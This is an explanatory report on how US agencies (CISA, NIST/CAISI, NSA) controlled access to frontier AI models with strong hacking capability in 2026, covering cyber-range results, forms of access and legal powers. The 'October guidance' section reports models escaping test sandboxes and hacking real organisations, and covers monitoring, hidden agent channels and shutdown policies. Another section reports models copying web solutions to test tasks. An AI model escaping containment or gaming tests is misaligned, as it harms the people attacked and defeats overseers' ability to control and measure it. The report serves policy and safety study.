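# US Government Control of Access to AI Models with Strong Hacking Capability

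## What is restricted when a government restricts access to an AI model?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. During 2026, frontier models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that the US government began to take part in deciding who could use them. The government mostly made requests, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models.

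Restricting access to an AI model can mean different things. A government might want to stop certain people from using a service that runs on the developer's computers. It might let everybody use the service but want the developer to block the most dangerous kinds of help. Or it might want to prevent copies of the model's weights from getting out at all. These aims call for different legal powers, and if the weights do get out, the government cannot undo it.

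### What the models can do

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find software flaws, write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to gain access) and carry out network intrusions. An intrusion takes many small steps. The attacker maps the network, breaks into a weak machine, steals passwords or other credentials from it, and uses those to reach the next machine, continuing until they can reach the valuable data. A model does this through an agent, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output so that the model can choose its next command.

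The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with a sequence of weaknesses for the attacker to work through. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The attack ends when the attacker has copied sensitive data out of a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

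Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got to the end in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model. That one finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. (An earlier AISI figure for GPT-5.5, which appears in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, was 2 of 10.)

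With only ten attempts, the gap between three successes and six could easily be luck. Better evidence of progress between the two checkpoints comes from "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The spring results don't show how much of this would carry over to a real, defended network. In these ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. No one monitors the network, no defensive software is running, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

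AISI then built harder ranges, and by December it had a partial answer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

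So the objection that the ranges only test planted weaknesses is now much weaker, but the objection about defenders still stands. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it had no security team or incident response, and that AISI disabled an important Windows protection for stored credentials because it did not work in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share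 of British company networks unaided. Both statements can be true because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy's.

There is also some evidence from real software and hardware, rather than simulated networks. Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on "Easy" ones from 14% to 63%. The older model did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so the difficulty grades are presumably rough. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

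Actual attacks so far look less novel. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's finding that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

### Why the same skill serves defence

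To secure a network, a defender has to find its flaws, and often has to show that an exploit works before anyone will pay for a fix. Attackers do the same work up to that point. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Intruders could have run much the same search without reporting what they found.

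A rule based on the content of a request has trouble separating defenders from attackers. A hospital's security contractor and a ransomware gang can both ask a model to "find the flaw in this code and prove it is exploitable," and a developer that blocks the request turns away both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. To serve defenders without also serving attackers, a developer needs to know who is asking, which is a large part of why the debate in 2026 turned to access.

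### The forms of access

Developers can release a model in roughly five ways. They run here from the most control kept by the developer to the least.

1. Government-only use. Agencies are the only outside users. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before other partners get them.
2. Vetted partners. The developer picks a list of organisations, usually defenders, and often gives them a version with fewer restrictions (a trusted-access programme). Anthropic released Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and widened that to about 200 on 2 June, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq.
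3. A public API with safeguards. API access means that customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Safeguards are the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse and running classifiers, smaller automated systems that block harmful requests or outputs.
4. A public API without safeguards. The developer still runs the model, and can still see who uses it and close accounts, but it no longer filters what the model will do.
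5. Downloadable weights. Anyone can take a copy of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

The ordering is slightly too simple. An agency that runs a model on its own classified computers holds a copy of the weights, so the developer has less control over that user than over an ordinary API customer. Safeguards also sometimes fail. OpenAI reports that in its own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though classifiers and account monitoring may catch some of those.

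The December range results apply to the fourth form, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results measure what the models could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, or for a vetted user whose version had most of them turned off.

When users reach a model through an API, every request goes to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account, tighten a classifier overnight or switch the model off for everyone. A government that can compel the developer can compel any of these actions. Cutting off access stops the service, but it can't take back what users have already obtained, such as a list of flaws or a working exploit. It also can't recover outputs that a rival has used to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two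 Republican committee chairmen allege some Chinese developers did this to American models through fraudulent accounts.

A developer can't shut off access to weights it has released, because the files sit on machines it doesn't own and can't see, and each holder can copy them again. The model's tendency to refuse requests is encoded in the weights, so a user who can retrain them can try to remove it. A classifier that ran on the developer's servers doesn't come with the download. A government can forbid a release beforehand or, afterwards, pursue the people who host or use the model one at a time.

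Open-weight models limit how long a restriction on an API can matter. Haigh, citing AISI, put them 4 to 6 months behind the frontier and expected open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

### Advising, testing, requesting and ordering

Several US agencies are involved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and can issue binding operational directives, which the agencies running those networks must follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology may go to foreign countries and people.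 The National Security Agency (NSA), in the Defense Department, decides under the June executive order which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which government and industry check software flaws and decide which to patch first.

(In official documents since the autumn, CAISI appears as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president has told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

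What these agencies do about a model falls into four kinds of act, and press coverage often runs them together.

The government's mildest measure is advice. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing, including watching for unexpected activity and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law.

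Agencies can also test models. NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. A test does not restrict anyone by itself, though its result may prompt someone to act. Testing also usually depends on the developer providing the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing.

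Requests are harder to characterise. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. A White House official replied that it does not give approval for private companies' releases. The executive order supports the official's position, since it expressly creates no licensing requirement. But a company may find it risky to refuse a government that is also a customer and a regulator, and after June every developer knew that an order could follow. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate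 that is, because when he wrote in October the White House had still not published its framework for testing frontier models, which it had finalised two months earlier.

An order can place a legal duty on a model's supplier or on its users. The June order bound a supplier, requiring Anthropic to suspend access. A Homeland Security order against the Chinese company DeepSeek binds users, keeping the company's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems. Private companies remain free to use Chinese models, and some do, including Airbnb, which has built Alibaba's models into its customer support.

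### The events of 2026 by date

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- May: AISI reports that a newer Mythos checkpoint has completed both of its cyber ranges.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and Anthropic widens access to Mythos.
- 5 June: Trump signs a memorandum, NSPM-11, on making frontier models broadly available to national security staff.
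- June: The government orders Anthropic to suspend access to two models.
- Mid-July: The White House launches the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.
- 17 July: CNBC reports that the administration is choosing who may use new frontier models.
- August: OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra reaches "Critical", the level in its own safety framework for models that can attack hardened targets without human help.
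- 10 August: Axios reports that OpenAI is offering vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- August: The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* finds still unpublished on 10 September.
- 29 September: Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
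- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.
- 16 October: NIST, NSA and CISA publish their ten voluntary practices.
- 3 November: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 16 November: Commerce issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record.
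- 1 December: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.
- 2 December: NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office say that AI developers' discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but pose no immediate and widespread threat to it, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

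## What can CISA require, and what can it only advise?

CISA can issue binding orders to most federal civilian agencies, so it could make the Department of Agriculture stop using an AI model. It has no comparable power over AI developers and could not make Anthropic or OpenAI stop selling a model. Most of its work on frontier models in 2026 was therefore advice, coordination or help for defenders.

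### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describe it as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Congress created this power in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through CISA.

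Section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, limits CISA's directives. They do not apply to national security systems, which include those for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. They also don't apply to other Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. So a directive could not stop the NSA from using a model on its classified networks. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its own policies.

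Under the same section, Homeland Security can issue an emergency directive when an agency faces a substantial threat. The directive can order the agency's head to take "any lawful action" in operating a system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. This power could reach an AI company that hosts a model for the government, but it covers only agency information and "that portion of an information system" used by or for an agency. If a model were leaking agency data, CISA could make agencies disconnect from it, but the developer would go on serving everyone else. CISA could not direct a private bank's own use of a model over an API, because no agency system is involved.

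A directive can still influence which models the government uses. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes Directive 26-02, issued in February, which requires agencies to find and remove internet-facing devices that no longer receive support. CISA could presumably write a similar directive for a model it judged a security risk, much as Homeland Security has already ordered agencies to stop using DeepSeek. CISA would not have to warn the developer first, because the statute requires no notice to private companies before a binding operational directive. Congress can also remove a product from government machines by statute, as it did with TikTok in 2022.

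Even federal agencies don't reliably comply with CISA's directives. In September 2026 the Homeland Security inspector general published an audit of Directive 25-01, which required security settings for agencies' cloud services. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026) reports that 88 of 102 civilian agencies missed the June 2025 deadline for adopting the settings. Forty had already missed the deadline for listing their cloud accounts. SC Media's *Federal agencies fail to meet cloud security directive deadline* reports that 76% were still not compliant by February 2026.

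The inspector general concluded that CISA cannot compel agencies to carry out its directives (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). Agencies have a legal duty to comply, but Section 3553 makes OMB responsible for enforcing accountability, and CISA sent OMB a compliance record after each deadline. A directive against a particular model would probably work better than the cloud directive did, since blocking one service is easier than reconfiguring every account, but enforcing it would still depend on OMB.

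### Demands on private companies

CISA has a very narrow subpoena power under section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. If its analysts find an industrial controller at a water plant exposed to the internet with a known flaw, and can't tell who owns it, CISA can subpoena the internet provider for the information it needs to identify and warn the owner. The flaw must relate to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. CISA can't use this power for personal devices, and one subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems.

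CISA's *Subpoena Process* lists the only four kinds of information the agency can obtain by subpoena: a name, an address, the length and type of service, and a telephone or subscriber number (which can include a temporary network address). CISA coordinates each subpoena with the Justice Department, which can enforce it in federal court. Within seven days of learning the owner's name, CISA must notify the owner and state that any further contact is voluntary. CISA can therefore use a subpoena to find the owner of the vulnerable controller, but not to make the owner fix it. It also couldn't use one to obtain a developer's test results or the names of customers who appear to be hacking with the developer's model.

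The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will give CISA a wider power once its rule takes effect. Covered companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

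CISA missed the rule's statutory deadline in October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, private companies' reports to CISA remain voluntary, though other laws require some companies to report to other agencies.

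A large AI developer may well fall under the proposed rule, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors and the rule would cover most companies above the small-business size limits. If intruders stole a model's weights, the theft would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, which the developer would have to report. If a customer used the model to attack somebody else, the duty to report would more likely fall on the victim, because the developer's own systems would be intact. The final rule could change the reporting duty in either case.

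Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that the law will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". That seems right for reporting. Under the U.S. Code, CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report, the Attorney General can sue if the company ignores the subpoena, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. But the law only lets CISA enforce the duty to hand over information after an incident, and gives it no power to suspend a service or approve a customer.

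CISA depends on consent for most other information. Section 659 lets it exchange threat data with any willing company but requires none to take part. CISA's incident-response teams help private organisations on request. An AI developer that notices a hacking campaign on its API can choose whether and when to tell CISA.

### Directive 26-04

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA new duties but no new power over companies. The agency had 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian networks, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others obtain them. The order also made CISA one of several agencies working on the pre-release review of new models.

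Federal News Network reported that week that CISA was about to order agencies to secure large language models. The directive that CISA issued on 10 June was about patching ordinary software. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for it, because attackers who use AI may need less time to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. (A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still vulnerable.)

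Directive 26-04 ranks flaws by four questions:

- Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control of the machine?

The answers determine the deadline, which ranges from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least urgent flaws can wait for the machine's next major upgrade. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before it applied the patch. Guidance released with the directive recommends a faster routine for those cases, which starts within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue and ends with a written report within 72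 hours.

Better models should make the most difference to the question about automation. As they become able to carry out more exploits from start to finish, more flaws should move into the groups with earlier deadlines. The catalogue is less suited to the problem because it leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Agencies may therefore give a flaw that a model has just found a later deadline, even though an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

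The directive applies to contractors only if their contracts require it, but it tells agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use, responded within a week. Its notice, FedRAMP (2026), made matching rules on finding and fixing flaws mandatory by 7 December 2026. An AI company that sells a cloud service to agencies through the programme would have to follow those rules for that service. The rules govern how quickly the company repairs its software and don't restrict who else it serves.

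### The vulnerability clearinghouse

When organisations use models that find flaws quickly, several may scan the same program and send its maintainers the same reports, while other programs get no attention. The order addressed this through the Treasury-led clearinghouse, whose job includes dividing up the scanning, checking flaws and ranking patches. The Treasury was to consult CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service gives 2 July as the deadline for forming the clearinghouse, and the White House launched it about two weeks later.

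AI companies and infrastructure operators take part in the clearinghouse voluntarily. The order does not require developers to scan software, or software makers to repair the flaws that scans find. CISA can issue a directive requiring civilian agencies to act on the clearinghouse's findings, but it can only advise a private hospital running the same software.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* noted in June that the clearinghouse's governance was an open question. The order leaves open what the NSA may do with a flaw before the maker has patched it. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as defending networks, so it can have a reason to keep a useful flaw secret. A company deciding whether to share its findings would want to know the rule, and how the clearinghouse protects its list of unpatched flaws, which would be valuable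 to attackers.

### Getting models to defenders

Under the order published in the Federal Register, CISA must also "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for government bodies at every level and for critical infrastructure operators, including small ones such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools include covered frontier models.

CISA itself was slow to get full access to a model with strong hacking capability. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that the agency had received full access about a week earlier. That was roughly nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model and a week after it widened access to about 200 organisations. CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the agency responsible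 for helping civilian defenders was behind many private companies in using the model that had prompted the concern.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, announced on 3 June that CISA would begin giving federal agencies access to an AI platform that week. He told Federal News Network the same day that the platform was "still in flight", and that discussion had so far focused on a single vendor and a single AI capability. He wanted a repeatable process that would get information about flaws to people who could fix them.

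The word "facilitate" leaves developers a lot of discretion. CISA can negotiate for access, recommend a utility to a developer or share what a model has found, but the order doesn't require a developer to accept the utility as a customer. It also gives the utility no right it could enforce in court, and CISA's work under the order depends on funding from Congress. Even with access to a model, a small utility would need people to check the results and install patches without interrupting the water supply.

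### The October guidance

CISA gave its most direct advice to AI developers on 16 October, when it published voluntary practices with the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices mostly cover sandboxes, the isolated machines on which developers test what a model can do.

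*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes recommendations for technical controls on the sandbox and for outside monitoring tools that check whether a model has obtained privileges it shouldn't have. The agencies also recommend that developers search for hidden channels agents might use to leave each other notes. They want companies to write "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or test offline, and to involve executives in decisions to pause or restart. They also encourage companies to let independent auditors examine their controls.

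The guidance warns developers not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor a model under test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies did almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. A company could follow the advice by combining automated monitoring with human review and fixed technical limits, such as a sandbox with no internet access. That would take more time, and CISA cannot require companies to do it.

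The practices are meant to stop a model from escaping during a test. A developer that follows all of them can still give any customer it chooses access to the model.

### Staff, money and the case for a lead agency

CISA took on this work with a staff that had fallen from roughly 3,400 to 2,200 under the Trump administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee in June that it needs 2,800. The audit of the cloud directive suggests how the shortage limits the help CISA can give. The agency ran more than 80 outreach sessions for that directive but gave hands-on setup help to only 17 civilian organisations. The hospitals, banks and utilities in the June order are far more numerous, and many have fewer technical staff than a federal agency.

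Senate appropriators proposed a fiscal 2027 budget of about $2.68 billion for CISA on 12 November, according to MeriTalk. That would be about $77 million more than in 2026, an increase of only about 3%. The plan would provide more than $60 million for hiring into critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing of civilian agencies. The hiring money matters more than the total, because the order's tasks depend on people who can work with agencies and operators.

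It is also unclear how much the White House wants CISA involved. In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure, a job that overlaps heavily with CISA's existing work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported the next day that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. But CISA co-published the sandbox guidance eleven days after that early report, so the White House had not shut it out of AI policy altogether.

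Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed in August that the government designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats to it. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres and chips. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the argument that many other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one attack on an AI company could spread to several of them at once. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that affect more than one.

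Companies in a sector designated as critical can get federal incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. Model weights are an obvious candidate for this protection.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but possibly within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who would lead. The June order had already divided the work among agencies, with the Treasury running the clearinghouse and the NSA deciding which models are covered. If CISA led the sector, it would still need the NSA's classified assessments and the Commerce Department's testers, and it would have to do the extra work with about a third fewer staff than it used to have.

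I think there is a good case for having CISA protect AI companies and help their customers defend themselves, provided that Congress pays for the staff. The case for having it decide who may use a model is much weaker, because the designation would bring services and a higher place in the government's priorities but no power to suspend an API. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security shutdown powers. Without a law of that kind, a lead agency could only ask a developer to cut off a customer.

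## What can NIST and its AI testing centre do?

NIST can measure a model's hacking ability and recommend how the developer should handle it, but it has no power to license models or stop a release. Its tests matter for access mainly because a more powerful part of the government may act on the results.

### How NIST guidance becomes binding

A NIST document is only advice unless a law, a contract or another agency makes it binding. Federal agencies must follow NIST's core security standards because federal information security law requires it. A company that makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon may have to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive data because its contract includes them. FedRAMP bases its requirements for cloud services on a NIST catalogue of security controls.

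AI testing could become binding in the same ways. Congress could require a NIST evaluation before release, as some bills would, or agencies could refuse to buy models that NIST hasn't tested. A purchasing rule would pressure a developer with large government sales, but the developer could still sell an untested model to everyone else.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration set up CAISI inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute, following the president's October 2023 order on AI. The institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These covered access to new models, joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title.

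In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do even when the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests on classified systems. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

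The public has seen few of the results. CAISI's published reports from 2026 include assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies. American models appear in the reports as comparisons, so some of Mythos Preview's test scores are public. But CAISI's advice to Anthropic before a release stays private, along with any changes Anthropic made in response.

The White House then tried to limit publication further. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials had also made it take down the announcement of the May agreements. The report relies on unnamed sources. Any halt was incomplete, because CAISI published results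 for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said it had stopped publishing research.

### How CAISI tests hacking ability

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its testing method fairly completely. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, and it accessed the American comparison models through APIs. It ran each model in an agent program with a fixed budget, so that no model could score higher simply by making more attempts.

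One of the two main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. A weak exploit might only crash the engine, while the strongest lets an attacker run any code on the target (arbitrary code execution). CAISI checks for 16 kinds of progress and reports the percentage that the model achieved across all the flaws.

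ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a patch into an attack, the danger CISA cited when it shortened patching deadlines in June. Its results give little evidence of whether the model could have found the flaw without the patch.

The other main test, CTF-Archive Diamond, consists of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a program or system to get a hidden string of text. CAISI drew them from an Arizona State University training platform. The scores are the percentages that each model achieved:

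| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead on exploits but scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the puzzles, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If a government restricted models above a certain score, its choice of test would therefore affect which models it restricted.

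For these tests, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, but left their refusal training in place. The scores could therefore understate what someone could do with a version that lacked both.

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

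P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI scales its charts so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. If a model has a 50% chance on a task, a model rated 400 points higher should have about a 91% chance.

By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In an earlier assessment, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. These estimates help to judge how long an American lead might last, but they rest on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's skill. The different orderings of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that this is only roughly true.

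CAISI tests safeguards separately, with the developer's normal protections switched on. It gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker could probably get the model's help by leaving out the purpose. CAISI also warns that users who run the weights themselves can remove the refusals, so its results show only the minimum risk of misuse.

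### The test of Kimi K3

In July, CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network described earlier, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

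Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, did so only in April. One success is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed, but it shows that the model can complete the attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work.

The assessment was rushed. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score of 24% is higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own report. Different runs or a change in the setup might explain the gap, but it is a reason not to give much weight to differences of two or three points.

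The results came out in time to inform a decision about releasing the weights. But that decision was Moonshot's, and neither agency could make the company wait.

### Keeping the tests useful

A model with internet access can sometimes find the answers to a public test. When CAISI checked the records of its runs on Cybench, an older set of 40 hacking tasks, it found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task using a solution from the web and one where OpenAI's o3 had done so. Published flaws and solutions can also be in a model's training data, which is harder to detect than a web search.

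Tests become obsolete as models improve, even without cheating. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were outpacing benchmarks made of isolated tasks, which were a poor guide to behaviour in realistic settings. CAISI partly addressed this by testing Kimi K3 on a full simulated network. NIST also launched a programme in July that tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov. Hidden data prevents models from looking up or memorising the answers, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is good.

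### Guidance on misuse and security

The NIST document most relevant to access is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm, for example through a cyberattack. The draft advises developers to estimate the risk of misuse before deploying a model, add suitable safeguards, and protect the weights from theft. It also advises them to consider how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By that standard, there would be little reason to withhold a model if an open-weight model offered the same hacking skills.

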